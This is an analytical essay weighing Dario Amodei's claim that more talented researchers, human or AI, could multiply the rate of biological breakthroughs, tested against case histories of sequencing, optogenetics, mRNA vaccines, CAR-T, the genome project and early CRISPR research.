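# Returns to Intelligence in Biological Discovery: Do a Few Talented Researchers Drive Most Breakthroughs?

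## The argument that more talent would speed up biology

Biology advances partly through findings about particular genes, cells and diseases, and partly through breakthroughs, which are tools, techniques or concepts that much of the field comes to rely on. Examples include DNA sequencing and CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that researchers adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Historians and prize committees usually credit a breakthrough to a handful of people, and some of those people are credited with more than one.

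That pattern could have two explanations. Exceptional ability may be what biology lacks most, in which case more of it would bring many more breakthroughs. Alternatively, breakthroughs may arrive once the necessary tools and data exist, with able people competing to be first. Which explanation is right matters for how governments fund and train scientists and, more recently, for what to expect from artificial intelligence (AI).

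Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for the first reading in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, on methods for measuring proteins and on probes that record from small groups of neurons. He calls his predictions guesses, though he hopes they are educated ones. His company gains if people believe them, and he concedes that AI companies can come across as propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

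### The claim in Amodei's terms

Amodei starts from the view that a very small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing, several kinds of microscopy, mRNA vaccines, optogenetics (making a neuron fire by shining light on it) and cell therapies such as CAR-T, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a chosen target. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

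He argues that tools are powerful because biology is complicated and clean data are scarce. A cell contains thousands of interacting parts, and most measurements mix the effect of interest with many others. A good tool gets around both problems, and other laboratories can use it in their own research.

Amodei therefore argues that the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers", a claim he calls crucial. He expects AI to supply them. He envisions a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks at a time, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. Amodei stresses this because he thinks critics picture a program that only analyses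 data other people have collected. Once such AI exists, he expects biology to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's figures deserve some caution because he does not explain how he counted major discoveries or measured their share of progress. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as one discovery. "Microscopy" in his list, for example, covers many instruments that different people built over many decades. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, ten times as many major discoveries would increase the overall pace only 5.5-fold. Amodei avoids this result by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries and so speeds up with them. His conclusion relies a good deal on this assumption, which he does not argue for separately.

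### Three observations about past discoveries

Amodei supports the claim with three observations about how major discoveries came about. The first is that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill. If discovery were a random search, successes would be spread across the profession, and the time experiments take would more likely limit progress. However, he does not count the repeat discoverers, and skill is only one possible cause of repeated success. Early success brings money, staff and attention, which make later success more likely, a process sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. In any large profession, a few people will also succeed twice by chance.

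He also observes that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he notes, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work, and cites the history of mRNA vaccines.

These two kinds of delay have different remedies. More or better researchers might well have helped where the facts were available but nobody connected them. Where somebody had the idea but could not get backing, the talent was already there, and funders lacked money or good judgment. More gifted researchers would shorten this second kind of delay only if some of them sat on grant committees or if the new researchers needed little money. Each case also requires checking whether the discovery was feasible at the earlier date, because a necessary tool, dataset or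 prior finding may have been missing, which is easy to overlook in hindsight.

The third observation is that successful projects were often small and improvised, or were afterthoughts. Amodei concludes that ingenuity counts for more than concentrated resources. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the successes alone. If most projects in biology are small, most successes will be small as well, regardless of how much extra funding helps. One would need to compare the success rates of small and large projects. A cheap project may also depend on expensive equipment and data that somebody else paid for.

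### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Many discoveries depend on an earlier one, either as a tool or as knowledge. Amodei calls this "serial dependence" and accepts that it causes delays that talent cannot remove. But he thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He believes hundreds could be made if scientists were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know. He cites AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, as a proof of principle, while granting that it is a narrow tool.

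Amodei stops at a tenfold speedup because experiments take time and researchers must repeat and revise them, since some things cannot be worked out by logic alone. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very doubtful about 100 years of progress in one. Running many projects side by side multiplies the output but does not shorten the slowest project.

More generally, Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

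- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace;
- the need for data, without which even very clever people cannot choose between theories;
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws.

He thinks the first three matter most in biology, with human constraints mattering later, when a treatment reaches trials. He expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as intelligence makes it possible to work around them, for example by inventing a cell test to replace a slower animal test.

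In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a direct reply to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty thinks that Amodei passes too quickly over such limits. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will yield a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. McCarty thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because they restrict how many ideas researchers can test. He also thinks that tools like CRISPR ultimately come from a deeper understanding of cells, whereas Amodei thinks that tools produce the understanding. If McCarty is right, major discoveries depend on earlier slow work more than Amodei allows, and fewer of them can proceed in parallel.

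This is a strong objection to the tenfold figure, but it doesn't answer Amodei's second observation, which depends on long delays before anyone attempts a feasible project. Slow cloning explains why a project takes three years once someone has begun it, but not why nobody attempted it for twenty years.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) arrives at the same factor of ten by nearly opposite reasoning. It treats about 90% of scientific labor as routine work that AI can speed up, and the remaining 10% as a chain of new insights, each of which depends on the results of the last. Even if the routine work took no time, the chain would limit the overall gain to about tenfold. On this account AI cannot speed up insight, whereas Amodei expects AI to supply it in quantity, so the matching number lends little support to his reasoning.

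Clinical trials also limit how quickly treatments arrive. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Very effective drugs move faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei has since strengthened his medical forecast. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said in a November 2026 video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Amodei's later remarks, reported in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, were more guarded. He said there were only "early results" so far and that experiments and trials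 would still take time. Much of this dispute is about cures, but the rate of breakthroughs could rise tenfold without cures arriving within a decade, since a breakthrough is usually the beginning of a treatment's development.

### Average and marginal returns

Amodei borrows his central term from economics, where the marginal return to labor, land or capital is the output that one more unit would add. That return depends on what else is in short supply. In his example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes have run out. He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, meaning how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. The economist Benjamin Jones has since given the phrase a formal meaning in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), using a model of research with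 bottlenecks.

Returns to intelligence are the extra discoveries that come from adding cognitive ability while money, equipment, data and time stay fixed. A field can add ability through more researchers or more capable ones, and Amodei's AI systems would provide both. He defines intelligence broadly, as "a general problem-solving capability" that works across many domains and includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves open whether this is one ability or several.

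The historical record mostly shows the average return, meaning what each existing researcher has yielded so far. This can differ greatly from what an additional talented researcher would yield. Suppose that a field makes ten breakthroughs in twenty years and that two researchers make six of them, an average of three each. If nobody else would have made those six for another thirty years, the pair brought each one forward by thirty years, which adds up to 180 years of earlier use. If a rival team was one year behind on every one, the total is only 6 years. The papers, prizes and textbooks would look the same in both cases.

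If two more researchers of equal ability joined the field, in the first version they might make about six further breakthroughs, provided that many more are within reach. In the second, they would work on discoveries that someone else was about to make anyway, and the results would come a few months sooner.

Amodei's first observation, about the tiny number of discoverers, concerns average returns and fits both versions of the field equally well, while his tenfold claim is about marginal returns. The observation that discoveries came late connects the two more strongly, because an opportunity that everybody missed for decades is unlikely to have had rivals only a year behind. Returns could still fall as talent grows. The first hundred additional geniuses might find the neglected opportunities, while the next million might have to wait for laboratory space. Amodei expects decreasing marginal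 returns to intelligence, and cites them as a reason AI systems that build better AI would change the world less abruptly than some people imagine.

### Five steps and the evidence for each

The argument from the record of past discoveries to a tenfold speed-up has five steps. Each can be more or less true, so a weakness in one would often reduce the speed-up without eliminating it. A threefold increase in the rate of breakthroughs would still be extraordinary.

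1. *Discoveries are concentrated.* A small share of researchers must account for a large share of breakthroughs. Case histories of the main tools test this, along with counts of papers, citations and prizes. Both kinds of evidence record who received credit, which can differ from who did the work.

2. *The cause is skill, more than luck or resources.* Career statistics help here, because they can show whether a researcher's early successes predict later ones after allowing for how much that person published and what position they held. Events that move money without moving talent, or the reverse, help to separate the two.

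3. *The skill is largely cognitive.* Successful scientists may also be unusually persistent, good with their hands, well connected or willing to risk a career on an unpopular idea. Studies that compare scientists' test scores and other traits with their later achievements bear on this. The step matters more for AI than for people. A university that recruits a gifted biologist gets the whole bundle of traits, while a developer who builds a better reasoner may get only some of them.

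4. *More of that skill would yield new discoveries, or the same ones much earlier.* This is the question of marginal returns. Multiple discovery, where two or more teams make the same finding independently, suggests that the loss of any one team would have cost little time. Long avoidable delays, the years between the moment a discovery became feasible and the moment someone made it, point the other way. Natural experiments offer a more direct test: when a leading scientist dies, or a government expels a group of scholars, researchers can measure what happens to the fields they leave and the fields they join.

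5. *Nothing else soon becomes the limit.* Experiments, data, money and trials must be able to keep up with the additional ideas, or the ideas will queue. Economic models can work out how much a given bottleneck would cost, and AI systems already at work in biology provide a first practical trial. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a research group that the company formed in the spring of 2026 to find out whether general AI models can speed up discoveries of this sort. The group has had to build a laboratory of its own.

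## Case histories: who invented biology's main tools

The simplest way to check Amodei's first observation is to find out who made each tool on his list, what else those people made, how much the work cost, and who else was close to the same result.

### Frederick Sanger and sequencing

The British chemist Frederick Sanger is the clearest case of a repeat discoverer. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1958 for working out the structure of insulin, and shared a second in 1980 for a method of reading DNA.

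Proteins are chains of amino acids, and in the 1940s many chemists doubted that every molecule of a given protein had its amino acids in the same order. In 1943 Sanger joined Albert Chibnall's group at Cambridge, which was already studying insulin, one of the few proteins that chemists could buy in pure form. Sanger used a chemical that attaches a yellow label to the amino acid at the free end of a chain, so he could still identify that amino acid after breaking the chain apart. He then cut chains into short overlapping pieces and separated them by paper chromatography, which Archer Martin's team had introduced in 1944. He worked out the order within each piece and used the overlaps to fit the pieces together. The work took about ten years, even though insulin has only 51 amino acids.

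In 1962 Sanger moved to the new Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, set up by the Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, where he turned to RNA and then to DNA. In 1977 he, Steve Nicklen and Alan Coulson published a method for sequencing DNA. The researcher copies a strand of DNA in four tubes, each containing a little of a defective version of a different one of DNA's four letters. Copying stops wherever a defective letter goes in, so the tube for the letter A fills with copies that end at the As in the sequence. A gel sorts the copies by length, with one column for each tube, and the researcher reads the sequence by comparing the four columns side by side.

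Sanger had rivals in both protein and DNA sequencing. Pehr Edman published a different method for sequencing proteins in 1950, when Sanger was about halfway through sequencing insulin, and it later became the standard. Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert at Harvard published a chemical method for sequencing DNA ten months before Sanger published his, and Gilbert shared the 1980 Nobel Prize with him. Sanger's record is good evidence of unusual skill, but without him biologists would probably have begun sequencing proteins only a few years later, and DNA at about the same time, though with a method that was harder to automate.

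It is less clear what Sanger's skill was. In a 1988 memoir he rated himself best at doing experiments, all right at thinking and not much good at talking, though this may have been modesty. Experience may also have helped, since both of his great problems required finding the order of the units in a long chain, and by 1977 he had been doing that for over thirty years. He also wrote that his first Nobel Prize had brought him better facilities and excellent collaborators, an example of cumulative advantage.

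### Optogenetics

Neuroscientists had long wanted to switch on one type of neuron without disturbing its neighbors. The Japan Prize Foundation explains that drugs act too slowly because neurons change their activity within milliseconds. Electrodes are fast but stimulate whatever lies nearby.

The solution came from research on algae. Peter Hegemann wanted to know how *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, swims toward light. According to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), he suspected that its light sensor might also be an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through the cell membrane. He and Georg Nagel found the proteins responsible and called them channelrhodopsins. Blue light opens the pore and positive charge flows in, which triggers a signal if the cell is a neuron. In November 2003 Nagel, Hegemann and their colleagues described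 the most useful of these proteins, channelrhodopsin-2, and pointed out that it could excite mammalian cells.

Gero Miesenböck's laboratory had already made neurons respond to light in 2002, by giving them three genes from the fruit fly's visual system. *Lights up on the embryonic dance*, a 2026 review of light-controlled proteins, lists this alongside a light-controlled gene switch in yeast from the same year. Both came before the word "optogenetics". Miesenböck's system produced slow currents, which may be why few laboratories took it up.

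Ed Boyden, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had been thinking about the problem since 2000. *The Birth of Optogenetics* (Boyden, 2011) describes his late-night discussions that spring with Karl Deisseroth, a fellow student in Richard Tsien's laboratory. Their first idea was to attach magnetic beads to channels in the neuron and pull the channels open with a magnet. Boyden then became interested in opsins, light-sensitive proteins from microbes that biologists had studied since the 1970s. In May 2000 he asked for the gene for one of them, halorhodopsin, which he wanted to use to control neurons. He then left for a summer course, came back to his thesis work on movement and let the project drop.

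The two returned to the magnetic beads in October 2003. A few months later Boyden read the channelrhodopsin-2 paper and suggested writing to Nagel, who sent the gene. Deisseroth got neurons to produce the protein. Boyden spent July 2004 fixing the optics of a microscope in Tsien's laboratory outside working hours. At about one in the morning on August 4, he shone blue light on the first neuron he tried, and it fired. Feng Zhang, a graduate student, later built a virus that delivered the gene much more reliably, and the team published in August 2005.

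Grens, in *The History of Optogenetics Revised*, cites a report that Zhuo-Hua Pan at Wayne State University got channelrhodopsin working in neurons from the retina six months before Boyden's experiment. Pan presented the work at a conference in 2005 but struggled to get it into a journal, and his paper came out in 2006. Several other groups published on channelrhodopsin in neurons within months of the Stanford paper. Boyden writes that "the idea had been in the air".

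These dates suggest that someone else could easily have taken the last step. If Pan got his result in about February 2004, he got it roughly three months after channelrhodopsin-2 was published. If Boyden and Deisseroth had worked on something else, neuroscientists would have had the technique perhaps a year later, mostly because Pan had trouble getting journals to publish his work.

The halorhodopsin project is much better evidence for Amodei. In 2007 Xue Han and Boyden showed that this protein can silence neurons, using the opsin Boyden had asked for in 2000. The work was delayed in between because a student was busy. Deisseroth's group published the same finding a few weeks later, but he and Boyden had planned the experiment together seven years before. They hardly count as independent discoverers of the idea, so the close timing is not good evidence that someone was bound to make the discovery.

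Boyden's laboratory later found that bacteriorhodopsin, first described in the early 1970s, also silences neurons reasonably well. Boyden concludes that opsins could perhaps have entered neuroscience decades earlier. That is probably an overestimate, and a delay of five to ten years is easier to defend, because researchers first had to isolate the gene and then find good ways to put genes into chosen neurons. The viruses that do this well date from the 1990s.

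The experiments were cheap. Boyden estimates that a complete optogenetics setup costs a few thousand dollars, which fits Amodei's third observation, about small, improvised projects. But his team did about half of the channelrhodopsin experiments for its first paper on equipment in Tsien's laboratory (the paper did not acknowledge this, which he regrets), and the protein came from many years of publicly funded research on algae.

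### What the optogenetics team made next

The 2005 paper had five authors, three of whom are now also well known for other work. Zhang helped turn CRISPR into a tool for editing human cells.

Deisseroth's laboratory published CLARITY in 2013. Brain tissue is opaque largely because of its fats. CLARITY sets the tissue in a gel that holds the proteins and DNA in place, then washes the fats out, leaving a transparent brain that researchers can examine under a microscope without slicing it. Boyden's laboratory published expansion microscopy in 2015. It fills tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers and adds water, which makes the tissue swell more than fourfold in each direction. Researchers can then use an ordinary microscope to see details that were previously too close together to tell apart.

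This is an impressive record for one small group, although the number of breakthroughs in it depends on how one counts. The Gairdner Foundation's *Edward S. Boyden* lists five further optogenetic advances from his laboratory between 2007 and 2017, including the first effective silencing of neurons in live mammals. These could count as five discoveries or as one long project. Expansion microscopy and CLARITY are widely used, but much less of biology depends on them than on sequencing. By a strict definition of breakthrough, Boyden and Deisseroth each have one, along with several very good tools.

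Other people also did much of the work. Kwanghun Chung, a postdoctoral researcher, was the first author of the CLARITY paper, and the students Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg led the experiments on expansion microscopy. Several other laboratories were developing other ways to make tissue transparent at around the same time. Expansion microscopy had less competition, because most specialists were trying to build better microscopes and few had thought of enlarging the sample.

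Eric Betzig and Harald Hess, two physicists without academic posts, built a prototype of one of those better microscopes in Hess's living room in 2005. It located glowing molecules a few at a time and combined their positions into a very sharp image. They relied on a fluorescent protein that light could switch on, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had made in 2002. Two other teams published similar methods in 2006. Betzig shared a Nobel Prize in 2014, and that same year he published a design for a microscope that could film living cells with less damage.

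### mRNA vaccines and CAR-T

An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein, which the immune system learns to recognize. Katalin Karikó began working on mRNA treatments at the University of Pennsylvania around 1990. She failed to win grants, and in 1995 the university demoted her. In the late 1990s she met, at a photocopier, Drew Weissman, an immunologist who had his own funding.

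Karikó and Weissman had difficulty using laboratory-made mRNA because it inflames cells, which treat it as a sign of infection. They noticed that some of the body's own RNA does not do this and carries chemically altered letters. In 2005 they reported that replacing one of RNA's four letters, uridine, with a natural variant avoided most of the inflammation. They later found that the change also made cells produce much more protein. They shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

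More support for Karikó would not have solved the problem of delivering mRNA into cells, which is left out of the usual story of her neglect, the version Amodei cites. Bare mRNA falls apart quickly and barely enters cells. The vaccines wrap it in tiny fat particles that came from a separate line of research, much of it by Pieter Cullis and others in Vancouver. While working on a different kind of RNA drug, they spent years looking for fats that carry almost no charge in the bloodstream but become positively charged inside a cell, which helps to release the contents. The best versions arrived only around 2010. If funders had backed Karikó generously in 1995, she might have found the altered letters several years sooner and then had to wait for a way of delivering the mRNA.

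A third group had worked out how to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Governments and companies then paid for factories and for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. In 2021, CureVac tested a COVID vaccine that used unaltered mRNA. It was only about 48% effective, while the two successful vaccines were more than 90% effective in their own trials. This suggests that Karikó and Weissman's contribution mattered a great deal, although CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants.

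CAR-T therapy had even more contributors. It uses immune cells with an artificial receptor, which has part of an antibody outside the cell to recognize the target and a signaling part inside to start the attack. A Japanese team led by Yoshihisa Kuwana published such a receptor in 1987, and Zelig Eshhar's group in Israel published its own in 1989. Cells with these early receptors killed their targets in a dish but died out too soon in patients. Michel Sadelain in New York and Dario Campana in Memphis, among others, added a second signal that keeps the cells alive and multiplying. In 2011, Carl June's group in Philadelphia reported complete remission in two of three leukemia patients, and the United States approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017.

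No one in that sequence played nearly as central a role as Sanger did. The idea existed by 1989, and most of the next two decades went into growing cells, improving the viruses that carry the gene and running small trials. More talented people might have found the second signal sooner, but they would still have needed patients, clean rooms and time.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project produced a breakthrough on a planned budget. It ran from 1990 to 2003, cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and involved twenty centers in six countries. It is a serious counterexample to the view that small teams produce the important breakthroughs, because few resources in biology are used more widely than the human genome sequence.

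The Human Genome Project still depended on individual ingenuity. Its sequencing centers used Sanger's chemistry in machines descended from one that Leroy Hood and Lloyd Smith designed in the 1980s, which used colored dyes to mark the four DNA letters. John Sulston, who led the main British center, came from the MRC laboratory, where he had traced how every cell in a small worm develops.

Craig Venter's company Celera joined the race to sequence the human genome in 1998 with a faster plan. It broke the whole genome into fragments at once and used computers to reassemble them. Venter had already led the first sequencing of a free-living organism, a bacterium, in 1995, and in 2010 his team made a bacterial cell that ran on a synthetic genome. He is a repeat discoverer by most standards. But Celera also needed hundreds of machines and used the public project's data, so we can't tell how much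 of its success came from talent and how much from money.

| Tool | People usually credited | Their other major work | Others who were close or essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein sequencing (1955) | Sanger | DNA sequencing | Edman; Martin's team |
| DNA sequencing (1977) | Sanger; Maxam and Gilbert | Protein sequencing (Sanger) | Coulson, Nicklen |
| Optogenetics (2005) | Hegemann, Nagel, Deisseroth, Boyden | CLARITY (Deisseroth); expansion microscopy (Boyden) | Miesenböck, Pan, Zhang |
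| Single-molecule light microscopy (2006) | Betzig | Microscope for living cells | Hess; two other teams |
| mRNA vaccines (2020) | Karikó, Weissman | None on this scale | Cullis and others |
| CAR-T (1987–2011) | Eshhar, Sadelain, June | None on this scale | Kuwana's team, Campana |
| Human genome (2001–03) | The public consortium; Venter | Bacterial and synthetic genomes (Venter) | Hood, Smith |

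The repeat discoverers in the table worked mostly on instruments and laboratory methods. The two treatments are credited to entirely different people. This may be because a laboratory method can be shown to work in one night, as channelrhodopsin was, so a good inventor has time for several in one career, whereas a treatment can take most of a working life. If so, the pattern Amodei noticed depends partly on how quickly researchers can tell whether each kind of work has succeeded, and he would expect it to be weakest in medicine.

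### What repeat discoverers share besides ability

Successful discoverers have often trained under other successful discoverers. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found in 1977 that more than half of the Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States had worked under an older laureate. Two of Sanger's doctoral students, Rodney Porter and Elizabeth Blackburn, won Nobel Prizes for work other than his.

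The tools also come from a small number of places. At the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, Georges Köhler and César Milstein found how to make unlimited amounts of a single antibody, and Richard Henderson did much of the work behind imaging frozen proteins with electrons. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Nobel Prize Incubator* (2024) counts twelve laureates from two floors of one Harvard building. The magazine suggests that such places attract unusually creative young people and then instill in them a thirst for big problems. The clusters fit Amodei's argument well if these places mainly attract talent, but if they mainly create it or make better use of it, adding able people elsewhere would do less than the clusters suggest.

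The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth has studied the role of institutions most extensively. In *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (2002), he asked why some research organizations made more major biomedical discoveries than others. He and his colleagues wrote dozens of case studies of discoveries, covering about 200 organizations. *Institutionalizing Excellence in Biomedical Research* (2012), from the same line of research, links repeated discoveries at Rockefeller University to leaders who could bring different fields together, raise money, recruit varied people and criticize work rigorously without demoralizing anyone. It also warns that organizations tend to grow as they add fields, and that growth brings hierarchy and rigidity, which harm discovery.

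That finding affects how one might add talent. Ten times as many good biologists in the same universities could mean larger departments and more administration, with less than ten times the discoveries. Many new small institutes might avoid this, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Hollingsworth and co-authors recommend major investment* reports that Hollingsworth favors creating them. Some caution is sensible, because the Santa Fe Institute is itself among the examples of success given there. The institutional study of discoveries is also young, and Heinze (2009) notes a 2004 verdict that it was still in its infancy.

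The Howard Hughes Medical Institute built its Janelia campus in Virginia on the principle that great laboratories share traits others can imitate, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*. Janelia has since produced widely used neuroscience tools, including sensors that light up when a neuron fires. Its best-known laureate, Betzig, did his prizewinning work before the campus opened. It is hard to tell how much of Janelia's success comes from improving its scientists and how much from hiring people who were already very good.

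Large groups help too. A professor with thirty capable trainees has thirty chances a year of a major result, and the professor's name goes on every result. Such a professor could become a repeat discoverer mainly by being good at choosing people. Sanger, by contrast, kept his group small and worked at the bench until he retired.

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, argues in a *Chemistry World* column that intelligence and effort are necessary but not enough, and that particular habits matter too. Even among competent, hardworking researchers, he thinks too many have made several notable discoveries for luck to explain it. He draws on Robert Root-Bernstein's book *Discovering*, which distilled rules from inventive scientists' careers. The rules encourage researchers to work on problems they don't know how to solve, persist through disappointing results and be ready to abandon a favorite hypothesis.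 Lowe suspects that many people lack the temperament to follow them.

Temperament probably matters, but the rules are hard to use. Someone with disappointing results could persist or abandon the hypothesis, and either choice would fit the advice. Root-Bernstein drew the rules from successful careers, where everyone already knew which choice had been right.

The habit of building tools is easier to see. Boyden had trained in physics and electrical engineering, and he wanted to control brains before he knew how. After his first success, he stopped relying on luck and screened opsins from many microbes, which cheap DNA synthesis had made possible. This approach can be taught and works wherever many candidates can be tested, but it also favors people who can afford the tests.

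### How credit and selection distort the record

All these histories give too much credit to a few people, because science assigns credit that way. The Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet (2026, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*) gave the prize for optogenetics to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel. The rules allow no more than three winners. Critics objected to the omission of Boyden, the first author of the 2005 paper. In a column excerpted in Welborn's *Another Nobel Prize, Another Controversy* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody considers Boyden's contribution well documented, but adds that nobody has established whether academic rank explains the omission.

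Other committees chose different winners. The Brain Prize, which could name more people, went to six in 2013. The Gairdner Foundation honored Boyden, Deisseroth and Hegemann in 2018. The Lasker Foundation's 2021 award included Dieter Oesterhelt, who had studied microbial opsins since the 1970s, but not Boyden. Wiley Industry News reported that the 2022 Horwitz Prize went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Miesenböck. Neither Pan nor Zhang won any of these prizes.

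The number of repeat discoverers depends on these choices. Optogenetics adds nothing to Boyden's total if only Nobel Prizes count, but if authorship of the 2005 paper counts, it adds one discovery each for Boyden, Zhang and Deisseroth, making all three repeat discoverers. Journalism narrows the record further. Noema's *The Humility of Bioscientists* (2026) calls Venter "the pioneering cartographer of the human genome", although a few thousand other people might share credit for that work.

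A count of prizewinners would miss some of the people who contributed to these tools. Douglas Prasher isolated the gene for green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make chosen parts of a cell glow. His funding ran out in the early 1990s, and he sent the gene to Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien. They shared the 2008 Nobel Prize with Osamu Shimomura, who discovered the protein. At the time, Prasher was driving a shuttle van for a car dealership in Alabama. Such a count would also miss the evidence that biology had lost a capable researcher for lack of a grant.

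Selection is the deeper problem, because people write histories of tools that worked. Boyden and Deisseroth spent several months on the magnetic beads in 2003 and 2004, with the same training, colleagues and ability that they brought to channelrhodopsin a few weeks later. When another group announced a magnetic method for controlling neurons in 2016, three laboratories tried to reproduce it and could not. Channelrhodopsin-2, a natural algal protein, worked in neurons without any redesign, which Boyden calls serendipity. If the protein had poisoned the cells, he and Deisseroth would have been just as clever, but nobody would have written down what happened in Tsien's laboratory that night.

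## CRISPR, from unexplained repeats to gene editing

Amodei uses CRISPR as his main example of a discovery that came decades late. His dates are about right. A Japanese team published the first CRISPR sequence in 1987, and the first papers on editing human cells with CRISPR came out in January 2013. But in 1987 nobody knew whether the sequence did anything, let alone that it belonged to an immune system. How much of the intervening years biologists wasted depends on whether, at each step, they lacked an idea, data, an experiment or a journal willing to publish their work.

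Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) is the most detailed history, and is based on published papers, interviews and journals' rejection letters. Lander ran the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which was fighting the University of California, Berkeley, over patents on the technique. His account of 2011 and 2012, when scientists at the two institutions became rivals, therefore needs more caution than his account of the early years.

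### Repeats with no known purpose

In 1986 Yoshizumi Ishino, who had just finished his doctorate at Osaka University, was sequencing a gene from *E. coli* with Sanger's method. He worked about 14 hours a day for months in a special facility for radioactive materials, according to Asian Scientist's *On The Cusp Of CRISPR* (2020). Just past the end of the gene, he found five copies of the same 29 letters of DNA, each separated from the next by 32 unrelated letters.

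Ishino at first took the repeats for a mistake. They are nearly palindromic, so a strand of the DNA can fold back and stick to itself, which interrupts the copying that Sanger's method relies on. He spent about half a year repeating the experiment before he trusted the result. A laboratory can now sequence the same region in a day. He ended his paper by saying that the biological significance of the repeats was unknown.

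Ishino then left for Yale to work on something else. In 1996 he saw 18 copies of a similar repeat in the first complete genome of an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. He thought of returning to the repeats, but an enzyme from the same organism interested him more. He believes he would have kept studying the repeats if he had stayed in Osaka.

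It probably wouldn't have helped much in the 1980s. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, write that it was hardly possible to predict the repeats' function then, because biologists had sequenced so little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile elements. Ishino has an obvious reason to think so, but the later history supports him. The explanation lay in the stretches of DNA between the repeats, now called spacers. Many are copies of virus DNA, which nobody could recognize without the viruses' sequences for comparison.

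Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, Spain, came across similar repeats in the early 1990s in an archaeon from nearby salt marshes. He also assumed he had made an error, according to Nautilus' *The Unbearable Weirdness of CRISPR*. After finding Ishino's paper in the library, he reasoned that two such distantly related organisms would not share this structure unless it did something important. He studied the repeats for the next decade. When he joined the faculty at Alicante, the university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him, so he searched for the repeats by computer. By 2000 he had found them in 20 microbes.

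Mojica also suggested the name CRISPR, which stands for clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats. In 2002 a Dutch group reported several genes that sit next to the repeats in many species and called them *cas* genes, for CRISPR-associated. Researchers wrongly proposed that the system controlled other genes, repaired DNA or, as Mojica had suggested, helped to divide DNA between daughter cells.

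In August 2003 Mojica copied spacers one at a time into BLAST, a program that searches public databases for similar sequences. One spacer, from a strain of *E. coli*, matched a virus that infects many *E. coli* strains but not that one. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers, and only 88 resembled any known sequence. Two-thirds of those 88 matched viruses or plasmids (small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria) related to the microbe that carried the spacer. He concluded that microbes store fragments of invaders' DNA and use them to recognize the same invaders later.

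Mojica had tried the same search before and found nothing. Lander attributes the later success to the growth of the databases, and *The CRISPR tool kit for genome editing and beyond* notes that researchers sequenced many viruses that infect bacteria during the years of the Human Genome Project. This is unusually good evidence that a lack of data had held Mojica back, since he already had the right idea and the right program.

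### Rejected by journals

*Nature* rejected Mojica's paper without review in November 2003, saying the key idea was already known. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected it as lacking novelty and importance. Two more journals turned it down, and a fifth accepted it after a year of review and revision. Mojica and colleagues' *Intervening sequences of regularly spaced prokaryotic repeats derive from foreign genetic elements* appeared in February 2005, about 18 months after the discovery.

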